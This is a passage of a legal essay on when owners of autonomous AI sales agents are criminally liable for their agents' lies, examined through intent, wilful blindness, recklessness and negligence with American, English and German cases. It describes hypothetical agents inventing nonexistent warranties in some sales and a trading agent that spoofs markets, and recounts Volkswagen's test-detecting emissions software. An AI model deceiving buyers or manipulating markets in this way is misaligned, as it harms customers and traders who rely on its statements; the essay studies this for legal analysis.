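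An owner therefore has a defence if they believed that the shop really had a warranty, but not if they thought that everybody in the phone trade invents warranties. Even a careless belief is a defence, because carelessness is only evidence that the owner may not have held the belief.

### Wanting the money without choosing the lie

Legislators wrote both offences for speakers who know what they are saying. An owner who tells an agent to maximise revenue wants the buyers' money, so that half of intent to defraud is easy to prove. But the owner may not know that the agent has ever mentioned a warranty. In *Kousisis*, the Supreme Court described the crime as "intentionally lying to induce a victim into a transaction", and it is difficult to lie intentionally in a sentence one has never seen or thought of. Showing that the owner would have been pleased is not enough either, because a person can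 welcome the proceeds of a lie without having meant anyone to tell it.

Contract law avoids this problem. Gervais and Nay explain that American statutes on electronic transactions allow software to form contracts without human review, and that the decision to use the software for this purpose supplies the necessary intent. The shop might therefore have to honour the warranties that its agent promised, although nobody there committed fraud. The owner's response to such a claim could also be evidence of whether they intended to defraud. An owner who refunds all 400 buyers as soon as the lies are discovered looks much more honest than one who tells them to read the small print.

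In criminal law, a good deal depends on how the owner's instructions relate to the lie.

Intent is easiest to prove when the owner ordered the deception, for example by writing "tell hesitant buyers that the phone has a two-year warranty" while knowing that it has none. An order to deceive can also be less explicit. "Close the sale, whatever it takes" might be an instruction to lie or ordinary sales talk, and a jury would need other evidence to decide which.

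Sometimes the owner never mentions lying but sets a goal that the agent can meet only by deceiving people. For example, an owner might tell the agent to sell 400 warranties at $30 each when no warranty exists. According to *Proof of Fraudulent Intent*, a jury can infer intent from the scheme itself when injury to the victims is its "necessary result". English law reaches a similar result under *Woollin*, where a court may find that an owner who knows the agent is virtually certain to deceive buyers intends the deception.

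However, the owner must know that the goal cannot be met honestly. A manager who demands twice last year's sales may be foolish or too optimistic, and neither is fraud. The prosecution would have to show that somebody had told the manager that honest sales could not reach the goal, or that the manager had seen figures that made this clear.

An instruction to "maximise revenue" is different again, because it only creates an incentive to lie. Paying shop staff commission creates the same incentive, and commission alone is not usually taken as proof of fraud. The phone shop's figures also support the owner's defence. The agent made 9,600 of its 10,000 sales without the false promise, so it could sell phones honestly. The 1994 ruling in the Justice Department's manual requires evidence of intent from outside the plan when harm is not the plan's necessary result.

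Peterson and Nolette's hospital also falls into this group, because its agent could have raised receipts honestly. The hospital's order to obey the law is some evidence of good faith, but such an order takes little effort to write. It does not help an owner who also orders the agent to sell imaginary warranties.

### Trading software built to cancel its orders

Courts have some experience of finding human intent in the design of software. In 2011, the commodities trader Michael Coscia used two programs for "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept them. To buy cheaply, he had a program place a small buy order that he wanted filled and large sell orders that he didn't. The large orders made it seem that the price was about to fall, so other traders lowered their prices and sold to him. The program then cancelled the large orders and did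 the reverse to sell at a higher price. The cycle took less than a second, and he made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

Coscia said he had been willing to trade on every order, but the design of the programs made that hard to believe. They cancelled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, once the small order had filled, or if another trader began to accept a large order. A trader who wants to sell has no reason to withdraw an offer because someone is accepting it. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, compared with less than 0.1% of his large ones.

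The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that his client, Coscia, had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2017.

Coscia did not personally decide to place or cancel each order. His programs did that thousands of times, faster than he could have followed. He showed his intent by commissioning the rule they followed, and the jury could attribute that intent to every order the rule produced. The same reasoning should cover an owner who gives a sales agent a standing instruction to lie without knowing which buyers will hear the lie.

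It doesn't cover an agent that discovers spoofing for itself. Peterson and Nolette imagine a small trading firm that instructs its agent to maximise returns and obey securities law. The agent's training material contains a version of the US Code from before Congress expressly banned spoofing in 2010, so the agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it often. The trades might look identical to Coscia's, but nobody at the firm could testify as Park did, because nobody asked for a decoy.

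### A programmer whose client was the spoofer

Jitesh Thakkar's case shows that suspicious code may not be enough to prove intent. His Chicago company built a custom program for Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. One function kept Sarao's orders at the back of the queue by changing their size slightly whenever other orders arrived, so they were unlikely to be filled. In 2018 prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing.

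Sarao testified for the government at the trial in 2019, but his testimony didn't show that he and Thakkar had ever agreed to spoof the market. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy. The jury couldn't agree on the remaining charges, reportedly splitting ten to two for acquittal, and the government dropped the case.

The code and Sarao's trading records showed what the program could do and how Sarao used it, but not what Thakkar thought it was for. In Coscia's case, Park could testify about the program's purpose because he wrote the code and Coscia, his client, had explained it to him. Prosecutors had no equally good witness against Thakkar. They would face a similar problem with a developer who writes one unusual feature to a customer's specification, or an employee who types in a sales script that somebody else drafted.

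### Volkswagen's emissions software

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars had a much clearer purpose. It used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect when the car was undergoing an official emissions test. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the deception public in September 2015.

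Carmakers sometimes have legitimate reasons to reduce emissions controls, for example to protect an engine in extreme cold. It is much harder to think of a legitimate reason to reduce them whenever a car is not being tested. The goal that managers set also matters. If they keep demanding that an engine meet a pollution limit after engineers tell them it can't do so within the budget, they come close to ordering the engineers to cheat.

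In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. Two received prison sentences, the longer being four and a half years, and the other two received suspended sentences. The software left little doubt that somebody had meant to cheat, but it did not show who knew. That is much harder to establish in a large company, where the knowledge can be spread over many departments, than in a phone shop with one owner.

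Unlike American law under *Kousisis*, German fraud law requires the victim to suffer a financial loss. But it accepts a lower form of intent than American law, *dolus eventualis*, for the deception and the loss, although the defendant must still act for the purpose of enrichment. A German court could therefore convict an owner who wanted the revenue, seriously considered that the agent might be lying to get it, and accepted that risk.

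### An impersonation scheme in which AI was only a tool

Much of what people call AI fraud raises none of these difficulties. In November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced an indictment against three people over an alleged scheme to steal about $129 million from companies around the world. The charges are wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). An employee in a company's accounts department would get an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. The defendants then allegedly used AI to imitate the executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a phone or video call. They sent the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, who gave instructions for wiring the money.

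The Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) alleges an old kind of fraud, despite the impressive name it uses for the technology. People allegedly chose the victims, made up the story and took part in the calls, while AI altered how they looked and sounded. If the allegations are true, nobody could plausibly claim not to have known that someone was impersonating a chief executive. One of the most telling pieces of evidence is a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which prosecutors say one defendant used to sound like a real lawyer.

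The three were arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests were pending when prosecutors announced the case. If it reaches trial, the parties are likely to argue about who took part and what each person did, so lawyers will probably learn very little from it about autonomous agents.

### Evidence of what an owner meant

Prosecutors rarely have a confession, and they don't need one to prove intent. *Proof of Fraudulent Intent* allows a jury to infer intent from all the circumstances, including what the defendant said and did, how the scheme worked, and victims' accounts of how it misled them. Complaint letters are also useful evidence, because a business that receives them and changes nothing probably knows that it is misleading people.

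With an autonomous agent, the most useful evidence is likely to be in the records of how the owner set it up and changed it.

| Evidence | What would suggest intent | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An order to mention a warranty that the owner knows is not real | The owner copied the text from a shop that had a warranty |
| Targets | A quota for warranty sales when there is no warranty | The target covered all revenue, and honest sales could meet it |
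| Edits | The owner deleted a ban on promising warranties after sales fell | The owner was shortening the instructions and missed what the line did |
| Test results | The owner saw lies in the tests and asked for more of them | The results went to someone who never passed them on |
| Messages | The owner joked to a friend about the "warranty" | The joke came after the lies had stopped |

Edits to the agent's instructions may well be the most persuasive of these kinds of evidence, because they can show an owner choosing between an honest version and a dishonest one. Suppose the original instructions included "never promise a warranty". On day 3 the owner reads a report that buyers keep asking about warranties and leaving. That evening the owner deletes the line, and the next morning the agent starts making false promises. The owner wrote nothing false, but it would be difficult to give an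 innocent explanation for this sequence. If the owner had deleted the line before reading the report, the deletion would prove very little.

The agent's account of its behaviour deserves more suspicion. Coscia's programs followed rules that Park could explain to a jury, whereas Peterson and Nolette point out that an AI agent's decision-making may be mostly opaque. Some agents write out their reasoning, so a log might contain a line such as "the owner wants me to offer a warranty". That line shows how the agent interpreted its instructions, but not that the owner meant them that way, unless the owner read it and approved.

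### Owner A

The case against Owner A is strong in both countries. Suppose A instructed the agent to tell hesitant buyers about a two-year warranty, which would explain why only 400 of the 10,000 heard about it. A devised the plan to get buyers to pay, knowing that the promise of a warranty was false. The agent made the promise over the internet, as A expected. In England, A has also made a representation that A knew to be untrue, in order to gain money, and ordinary people would call that dishonest.

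The fact that the agent chose the buyers and the wording would not clear A. Coscia's programs chose when to place each order, and his convictions stood. It also would not matter if the agent sometimes ignored A's instruction and let hesitant buyers leave without hearing the lie, because the wire fraud statute punishes the scheme whether or not it succeeds.

The value of the phones would still affect the sentence. Federal sentencing guidelines base the recommended punishment for fraud largely on the victims' loss, generally minus the value of what they received. If each phone was worth $260 without a warranty, the loss would be about $16,000 rather than the $120,000 that the deceived buyers paid.

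In a real prosecution, the hardest thing to prove would probably be that A wrote the instruction. Several people in a small shop may share one login, and a contractor may have set up the agent. Investigators would want the version history, evidence of who made each change and when, and any messages in which A discussed the warranty. If A's lawyer could plausibly argue that a sales manager wrote the instruction, the prosecution would still have to prove what A knew.

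## When the deployer saw the risk: wilful blindness and recklessness

Owners B and C never told the agent to lie, but both had seen it do so. B read transcripts of real sales on day 10, and C saw four lies in 100 test sales before the launch. Without an order to lie as evidence, a prosecutor has to build the case on what they knew or suspected and what they did next. Some owners in their position would rather not know, and courts have long dealt with that through the doctrine of wilful blindness.

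### Wilful blindness

If an offence requires knowledge, people have an incentive to avoid finding out. In an 1882 American trial, the judge told the jury that a defendant could not "close his eyes, when he pleases, upon all sources of information" and then plead ignorance. English courts had reached much the same view about 20 years earlier.

The modern federal test for wilful blindness comes from a civil patent case in the U.S. Supreme Court, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc., et al. v. SEB S. A* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and sold the copies to one of SEB's American competitors. The fryer had no US patent markings because Pentalpha had bought it in Hong Kong. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check whether the design infringed any patents but didn't tell him it was a copy, and he failed to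 find SEB's patent. When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it could not have knowingly encouraged others to infringe a patent it had never heard of.

The Court ruled against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. It held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha's chief executive was named as an inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to create "plausible deniability".

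The lower court had used a test that was easier to meet, "deliberate indifference to a known risk". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected it because a known risk can be much smaller than a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent without trying to avoid the truth. Someone who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, which is not enough for wilful blindness.

Under the Model Penal Code, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists usually counts as knowledge of it. This rule is easier to satisfy in one way, because the prosecution need not prove that the defendant avoided learning the truth. But it covers only existing facts. For a future result, such as a buyer paying because of a lie that the agent hasn't yet told, the Code requires practical certainty. The rule is therefore more useful against an owner who suspects that a running agent is lying than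 against one who is deciding whether to launch it.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, wrote that "[w]illful blindness is not knowledge", since a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge, and compared a defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying in the witness box with one who knowingly arranges the perjury. He objected that the majority seemed to be using a patent case to settle the rule for every federal crime that requires knowledge, without hearing from criminal defence lawyers.

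Kennedy was probably right about the ordinary meaning of the word. But his objection would help few defendants in practice, because he accepted that attempts to avoid evidence can help prove actual knowledge. Nearly all the federal appeals courts had also already adopted the doctrine in criminal cases.

### Switching off the logs

Suppose an owner has never read a transcript, and three buyers write in the same week to ask about a warranty that the agent promised them. The relevant probability is that the agent deceives some buyers, since that is the fact the owner may be avoiding. Three similar letters make it very likely, even though the agent lies in only 4% of sales.

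| What the owner does | Is it wilful blindness? |
|---|---|
| Reads the letters and switches off the agent's logs that evening | Probably, unless there is another good reason for the timing |
| Hires a consultant to check the agent but hides the letters | Probably, because this closely resembles what Pentalpha did with its lawyer |
| Reads the letters, leaves the logs on and never opens them | Uncertain in federal court, but probably knowledge under the Model Penal Code |
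| Switched off the logs before launch to save on storage | No, because the owner suspected nothing at the time |
| Receives one vague complaint and forgets about it | No, though it may be careless |

An owner who never opens the logs is a difficult case for wilful blindness. The U.S. Supreme Court required "deliberate actions", and leaving a file closed is hardly an action. But one of the decisions it cited as agreeing with this requirement, from the Eighth Circuit, covered a defendant who "intentionally failed to investigate". A prosecutor would want a message in which the owner explains why they didn't open the logs.

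Wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, and fraud also requires intent to defraud. A jury would still have to infer that the owner meant buyers to pay because of the lies. That inference isn't difficult if the owner avoided the evidence in order to keep selling.

### Reckless indifference to the truth

Several American appeals courts allow prosecutors to prove fraud by showing a mental state short of knowledge. In *United States of America v. Edward B. Boyer* (Third Circuit, 1982), Carl Benson appealed against his convictions for mail fraud and securities fraud. The trial judge had told the jury that reckless indifference was equivalent to intentional misrepresentation, and had distinguished it from negligence. Benson argued that this instruction weakened the offences' intent requirement.

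The court upheld his convictions. Civil fraud already covered false statements made with reckless disregard for the truth, and the judges saw no reason to think that Congress wanted to require a different state of mind for criminal fraud. They cited decisions from the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits that had reached the same conclusion.

A person can intend to deceive by being reckless. A seller who tells a customer that a phone is waterproof, with no idea whether it is, pretends to know and is aware of the pretence. The customer pays partly because the seller seems to know.

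Courts differ over whether recklessness can prove intent to defraud. *Boyer* allowed a jury to infer intent to deceive from a reckless misstatement. The Sixth Circuit's model jury instructions use reckless indifference only to define a false statement and list intent to defraud as a separate element. The Eleventh Circuit also requires both elements. Even the Third Circuit, which decided *Boyer*, now lists intent to defraud separately in its model instructions for mail fraud. In the Department of Justice's archived manual, one page treats reckless indifference as showing fraudulent intent, while the page before it requires "specific intent to defraud".

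The difference matters most for a seller who makes unchecked claims but sincerely hopes they are true. The *Boyer* instruction would let a jury convict that seller for recklessness about the facts. Under the other instructions, the jury could find the claims reckless and still acquit because the seller did not mean to cheat anyone. In *Kousisis*, the Supreme Court described wire fraud as "intentionally lying", which gives defence lawyers some help, although the case wasn't about recklessness.

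None of this quite fits an autonomous agent. Reckless indifference concerns a person who makes a statement without caring whether it is true. Owner C knew that the shop had no warranty but didn't know whether the agent would promise one, so a court would have to extend the doctrine to people who don't care whether their agents will make false statements. A prosecutor could argue that an owner shouldn't escape liability by having an agent do the talking. But this would widen a crime with a 20-year maximum sentence, and American courts are supposed to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. It would be better for Congress to make that change.

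An owner who ignores warnings is much easier to convict when the offence requires only recklessness, or something close to it. Just Security describes the California case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two large, aggressive dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs in about 30 incidents, and Knoller admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. She kept walking them through the building without muzzles until they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. California's Supreme Court held that this form of murder requires awareness of endangering another person's life, but that the defendant need not want the death or think it highly probable. After a long dispute over that standard, a judge reinstated the conviction.

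Like an autonomous agent, a dog chooses its own actions and can't be guilty of anything, and its owner may have seen what it tends to do. If the shop's agent had been giving buyers dangerous advice about damaged batteries, C's test results might have supported a homicide charge.

Evidence that a company knew of a risk doesn't guarantee a conviction. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company.

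### Owner B and the sales after day 10

A person is guilty only if the act and the fault exist at the same time. A shopkeeper who sells a fake watch believing it is genuine does not become a fraudster by learning the truth a week later. So B did not commit fraud through the roughly 67 lies before day 10. The case against B rests on the roughly 333 lies that followed, in sales worth about $100,000.

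The Second Circuit applied this timing requirement in a 2016 case against the mortgage lender Countrywide. The government had won civil penalties by arguing that Countrywide committed mail and wire fraud when it sold poor-quality mortgages to government-sponsored buyers. The appeals court reversed the judgment because knowingly breaking a promise that was honest when made is a breach of contract, not fraud, and the evidence did not show that Countrywide intended to defraud the buyers when it made its contractual promises.

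B's case is different because the agent kept making new promises. The agent told the lie to each of the 333 buyers after B had learned that it was lying, so B had that knowledge at the time of each deception.

B would still be entitled to a little time to react. The agent deceived six or seven buyers a day, who together paid about $2,000. If B had switched it off on day 12, only about 13 of the lies would have come after B read the transcripts, and a jury might accept that B needed two days to find out what was wrong. B would find it much harder to explain a delay of 50 days.

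B's lawyer could argue that B merely failed to act during those 50 days. English judges considered a similar argument in *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969). A driver stopped his car on a police officer's foot, possibly by accident, and then refused to move it. Two of the three judges held that leaving the wheel there was part of a continuing act, so it was enough that he formed the intent after the act had begun. The third judge thought the driver had merely failed to act.

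An agent that makes about 167 sales a day while its owner keeps supplying the phones is a better example of a continuing act than a parked car. According to the Department of Justice's manual, continuing to run a business after learning that its sales claims mislead people can itself show a scheme to defraud.

A pure failure to act would be more unusual. Suppose B had sold the shop on day 9, still had a working password on day 10, and read the transcripts out of curiosity. B would no longer be selling anything, so the prosecution would have to find a duty to intervene. *Miller*, the case of the smouldering mattress, might supply one if B had set up the agent, but an American court would probably want a clearer source for the duty.

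Under the Model Penal Code, possession counts as an act if the person knowingly acquired the thing, or has been aware of having it for long enough to get rid of it. A similar rule for running software would give B only enough time to find the off switch before leaving the software running counted as an act.

B also argues that knowing about the lies isn't the same as intending them. Just Security cites *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case in which the Supreme Court held that a platform does not aid terrorists merely by knowing that they use it and failing to do more to stop them. The case is little help to B because it concerned responsibility for other people's wrongdoing, whereas B's own shop made the false promises and kept the money.

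The strongest evidence in B's favour would be an attempt to stop the lies. If B reported the problem to the developer on day 10 and refunded the earlier buyers, a jury might believe that B wanted honest sales but handled the problem badly. Without such an attempt, the natural inference is that B liked the income and let the deception continue.

### Owner C and 10,000 sales

C knew only the rate of lies, and had learned it before the launch, when no real buyer had yet heard one. C could not know which buyers would.

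If an agent lies with probability *p* in each sale, and the sales are independent, the chance that all *n* sales are honest is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one lie is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even with a lie rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 0.99995 over 10,000 sales.

| Sales | Chance of at least one lie at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of at least one lie at 4 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4% |
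| 100 | 9.5% | 98.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | Over 99.999% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | Over 99.999% |

C's test found four lies in 100 sales, so the agent's true rate of lying could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Over 10,000 sales, that would mean roughly 100 to 1,000 lies, so C had no sensible reason to expect none.

C was practically certain, or would have been after a moment's thought, that some buyers would pay because of a false promise. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows of a result if they are practically certain it will happen. C didn't have to know which buyers would pay, just as someone who throws a grenade into a crowd can know it will kill people without knowing whom.

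Read literally, then, the Code seems to count C's state of mind as knowledge. But the same reading would apply to many people whom nobody regards as criminals. A company that builds enough tunnels and tower blocks can be practically certain that some of its workers will die, even if it follows every safety rule. Few people would say that it knowingly kills them in the sense required for murder.

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Kenneth Simons, an American scholar of tort and criminal law, distinguishes knowing that an act will almost certainly harm a particular person, or someone in a small group, from knowing that a large activity will almost certainly harm somebody. He calls the second kind of knowledge statistical and argues that it is usually much less blameworthy. For civil wrongs, the American Law Institute's guidance on intentional harm similarly limits the idea of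 substantial certainty to a particular victim or a small class of potential victims in a localised area.

One good reason for the distinction is that, without it, a business's size alone would turn carelessness into knowledge. Suppose a small shop and a national chain use the same agent, which lies in 1 sale in 1,000. The shop makes 100 sales, and the agent will probably not lie in any of them. The chain makes 10,000, and the agent will almost certainly lie in at least one. Since the chain treats each customer as the shop does, it seems strange that only the chain should count as knowing.

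The Code's definition of recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, so a jury can consider whether a tunnel was worth building and how much the company spent on safety. The definition of knowledge has no such requirement. If statistical certainty counted as knowledge, the builder would need a separate defence to avoid conviction, even for a responsible project.

Critics can reply that the builder is innocent because the project is justified, not because the builder's knowledge is statistical. The workers accept a known risk in return for wages, and no one can build a large tunnel without risk. C's buyers agreed to no such risk. C could have delayed the launch and corrected the agent, and a false warranty has no social value to set against the harm.

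The number of decisions may matter too. The builder makes thousands of separate decisions over several years, while C made one decision that covered all 10,000 sales. If a man puts one poisoned bottle among 10,000 on a supermarket's shelves, he exposes each customer to a tiny risk, but he knows that he will probably poison somebody. C's launch looks similar, except that it involved the equivalent of around 400 poisoned bottles.

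These replies work well against C, but less well against an owner whose agent lies once in 1,000 sales. An employer with thousands of human salespeople can be practically certain that some of them will lie to customers this year, and nobody calls that employer a fraudster for staying in business. C is different because C's agent lies often, and C was warned about this specific lie and could easily have fixed it. A jury weighs these facts when deciding whether someone was reckless, which is probably the best description of C.

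Even if a court accepted that C had knowledge, a federal prosecutor charging wire fraud would also have to prove intent to defraud, and C might have been just as happy with 10,000 honest sales. A person can know that something will happen without intending it, as airlines know that they will lose some suitcases this year.

The comparison with airlines fails if C wanted the agent to lie because the lies produced sales. Suppose the test report showed that the agent closed all four sales in which it promised a warranty but only half of the others, and C wrote "leave it as it is". That would be strong evidence that C had adopted the deception to make money, and would put C close to Owner A. C's position would also get worse if C read a daily report after the launch and saw the agent promising warranties in real sales. From that day on, C would be in the same position as Owner B.

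### The same launch in England and Germany

English prosecutors have a better argument against C than American prosecutors do, because the Fraud Act covers implied representations as well as express ones. By putting an agent in the shop to answer questions, C arguably told every buyer that the agent's answers were a fair guide to what the shop was selling. C made that representation deliberately, to get sales, and knew from the tests that it might be misleading. On this argument, prosecutors would not have to rely on the agent's promise of a warranty, which C did not personally make and did not know any particular buyer would hear.

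On this view the words "might be" matter a great deal, because C's doubt is about whether C's own implied statement is true. The prosecution wouldn't need to prove that C foresaw the lie in a given sale. It would still have to prove dishonesty, but a jury might well think it dishonest to launch a sales agent that had invented warranties in 4% of its tests.

The argument is untested and could reach too far. Every firm with a chatbot knows that the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, so all of them might be making a misleading representation. The requirement of dishonesty would protect most of them, and a clear notice about errors would change what a firm implies. A general notice should not protect C, who knew of a specific false promise and could have warned buyers that the phones had no warranty.

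The same argument applies more strongly to B, who knew from day 10 that the agent was misleading real buyers. English prosecutors could also rely on *Woollin*. If the agent lied in a steady 4% of sales, the chance of a day's 167 sales passing without a lie was about 0.1%. A jury could find that B appreciated that more deception was virtually certain, and could find from this that B intended it.

In Germany, B's failure to switch off the agent could count as fraud by omission if B had a legal duty to prevent the harm. German courts recognise such a duty for people who have created a danger. B would find it hard to deny intent, because B knew about the deception.

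C's case would depend on *dolus eventualis*, and therefore on C's attitude to the lies. If C wrote to a colleague, "A few people will hear about a warranty, and we'll deal with the complaints," that would be good evidence that C accepted the deception, but the prosecution would also have to show that C accepted the buyers' loss.

Now suppose that C told the agent never to mention warranties, ran 20 more test sales, saw no lies and launched it, believing the problem was solved. This was a poor check, because if the instruction had no effect and the agent still lied 4% of the time, 20 tests would show no lies about 44% of the time. A German court would have to decide whether C genuinely trusted that the fix had worked or merely hoped it had. If C's trust was genuine, C was only negligent, and Germany has no offence of negligent fraud.

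## When the deployer should have seen the risk: criminal negligence

Owner D launched the sales agent without testing it and never read a transcript. Suppose D wasn't avoiding the truth, and it never occurred to D that software might invent a warranty. Then D neither knew of the false warranty nor consciously took a risk, so a prosecutor can argue only criminal negligence.

### How prosecutors prove it

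The leading English case is *R v Adomako* (1994). John Adomako was the anaesthetist at an eye operation when the patient's oxygen tube came loose. An alarm sounded about four and a half minutes later. He tried several remedies but never checked the connection, and the patient's heart stopped. An expert witness said that a competent anaesthetist would have spotted the problem within 15 seconds. A jury convicted Adomako of manslaughter, and the House of Lords upheld the conviction.

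The prosecution had to prove that he owed the patient a duty of care, that he breached it, that the breach caused the death, and that his negligence was bad enough to be criminal. Lord Mackay admitted that the last step is somewhat circular, since the jury must decide whether something is a crime by considering whether it is bad enough to be one. Courts later added the requirement that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death.

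*R v Rose* (2017) made that requirement harder to meet. Honey Rose, an optometrist, gave a seven-year-old boy a routine eye test but failed to examine the backs of his eyes properly. A proper examination would have revealed swelling caused by fluid building up in his skull, and he died five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction, holding that the jury must consider what a reasonable optometrist would have foreseen from the facts Rose actually had, excluding anything she would have learned from a proper examination.

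This makes it harder to punish a failure to test. If an untested sales agent gave a customer fatal advice about a damaged battery, an English prosecutor would have to show that the danger was obvious to someone who knew only what the owner knew, not what testing would have revealed.

### Two drivers who stopped watching

Prosecutors have already charged people with carelessness in supervising automated cars.

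In March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel of a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her and didn't brake in time. Prosecutors said Vasquez had been watching a television talent show on her phone, while her lawyers said she had only been listening to it.

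A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness but not a death.

Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. But in March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county prosecutor who reviewed the case, announced that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She explained little of her reasoning. One likely difficulty is that Uber's mistakes were spread over many engineers and managers, none of whom had done anything as easy to describe to a jury as looking at a phone. Polk also made her decision eight months before the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, published its findings.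 The Board blamed the crash mainly on Vasquez's inattention but also criticised how Uber had assessed risks and supervised its operators.

Kevin Aziz Riad was driving his Tesla in Gardena, California, in December 2019, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. The car left a freeway, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel, but nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and a judge sentenced him to two years' probation in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

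In both cases the person in the driver's seat had a clear legal duty to watch the road. But people's attention drifts when they watch a machine that nearly always works. A company that relies on a bored human as its main safety measure may be at least as careless as the human, though prosecutors find the human much easier to charge.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this problem by changing who is responsible for the driving. Before a car can legally count as self-driving in Great Britain, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. While the authorised system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" and is generally immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding and careless driving.

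The immunity has limits. If the car prompts the user to take over, it must allow enough time to do so, and a user who ignores the prompt becomes responsible again when that time runs out. The user must also be fit to drive throughout.

If its cars drive badly, the company mainly faces regulatory penalties, such as fines or the loss of its authorisation. It doesn't automatically inherit the driver's criminal liability, but it can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the authorities or giving them false information. Ministers expected the full system to start in the second half of 2027.

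The Act would not have protected Vasquez or Riad, because it covers only authorised self-driving systems, and both had a duty to keep watching. Its main benefit is that everyone knows before a journey who is responsible for what. No similar scheme sets out how closely a shop owner should supervise a sales agent.

### Why careless deception is rarely a crime

Most negligence offences protect people from death or injury, and some protect the environment. The Model Penal Code criminalizes negligence in only a few cases, including homicide, injuries caused with a deadly weapon, and damage caused with fire or explosives.

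The federal Clean Water Act goes further, because ordinary carelessness is enough for some of its crimes. Edward Hanousek supervised a railway construction project in Alaska where a worker using a digging machine accidentally broke an oil pipeline and polluted the Skagway River. Hanousek was at home, but his team had stopped protecting that part of the pipeline. The trial judge sentenced him to six months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1999.

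A careless supervisor can go to prison for an oil spill, but Owner D can't go to prison for 400 false promises. One reason is that courts can order a seller to refund a buyer, but they can't reverse a death. Another is that businesses make a great many statements to customers, and some will always be wrong. If every careless statement risked a prison sentence, firms might say very little and leave out things that customers need to know. Fraud also has a different moral basis from pollution. A river is just as dirty whether someone polluted it by accident or on purpose, but most people wouldn't call an accidental false statement cheating.

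These reasons are weaker when software makes the same false promise hundreds of times. A shop assistant who misremembers the warranty terms might mislead a few customers before someone corrects the mistake. D's agent misled 400, and many of them won't bother to pursue a claim over part of a $300 purchase.

### Who could be charged in the hospital example

Whether negligence is enough for a criminal charge depends on the type of offence. In Peterson and Nolette's example, a hospital's billing agent starts to overcharge the government. The technicians may have given the agent too little training or too few restrictions, and the billing staff failed to notice the wrong codes, but negligence of that kind is not enough for health care fraud.

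A prosecutor can't solve this by treating the agent's conduct as a manager's crime. Peterson and Nolette argue that constitutional due process generally prevents courts from imprisoning people without "some form of personal blameworthiness". They cite a 1983 decision in which Georgia's highest court overturned the conviction of a convenience-store company's president for an employee's sale of alcohol to a minor. The president had not taken part in the sale or known about it.

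Suppose the same hospital used an agent to set drug doses, nobody checked it, and a patient died of an overdose. The managers would still have meant no harm, but a prosecutor could consider a homicide charge because negligence can be enough for that crime.

The billing example also favours the defence, because it assumes that nobody noticed anything while the overcharging lasted. In a real hospital, somebody sees the accounts, and if receipts rose by 20% in a month when the hospital treated no more patients than usual, the finance director would probably want to know why. A director who asked and received a plausible but wrong answer might still be only careless, but one who told the staff not to look into it would be much closer to wilful blindness.

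Peterson and Nolette expect civil claims to fill part of the gap, but the False Claims Act, the best-known civil statute against overcharging the government, also requires more than negligence. It allows triple damages against people who know that a claim is false, deliberately ignore the truth or recklessly disregard it. If the hospital was merely careless, the government might recover only the overpayments.

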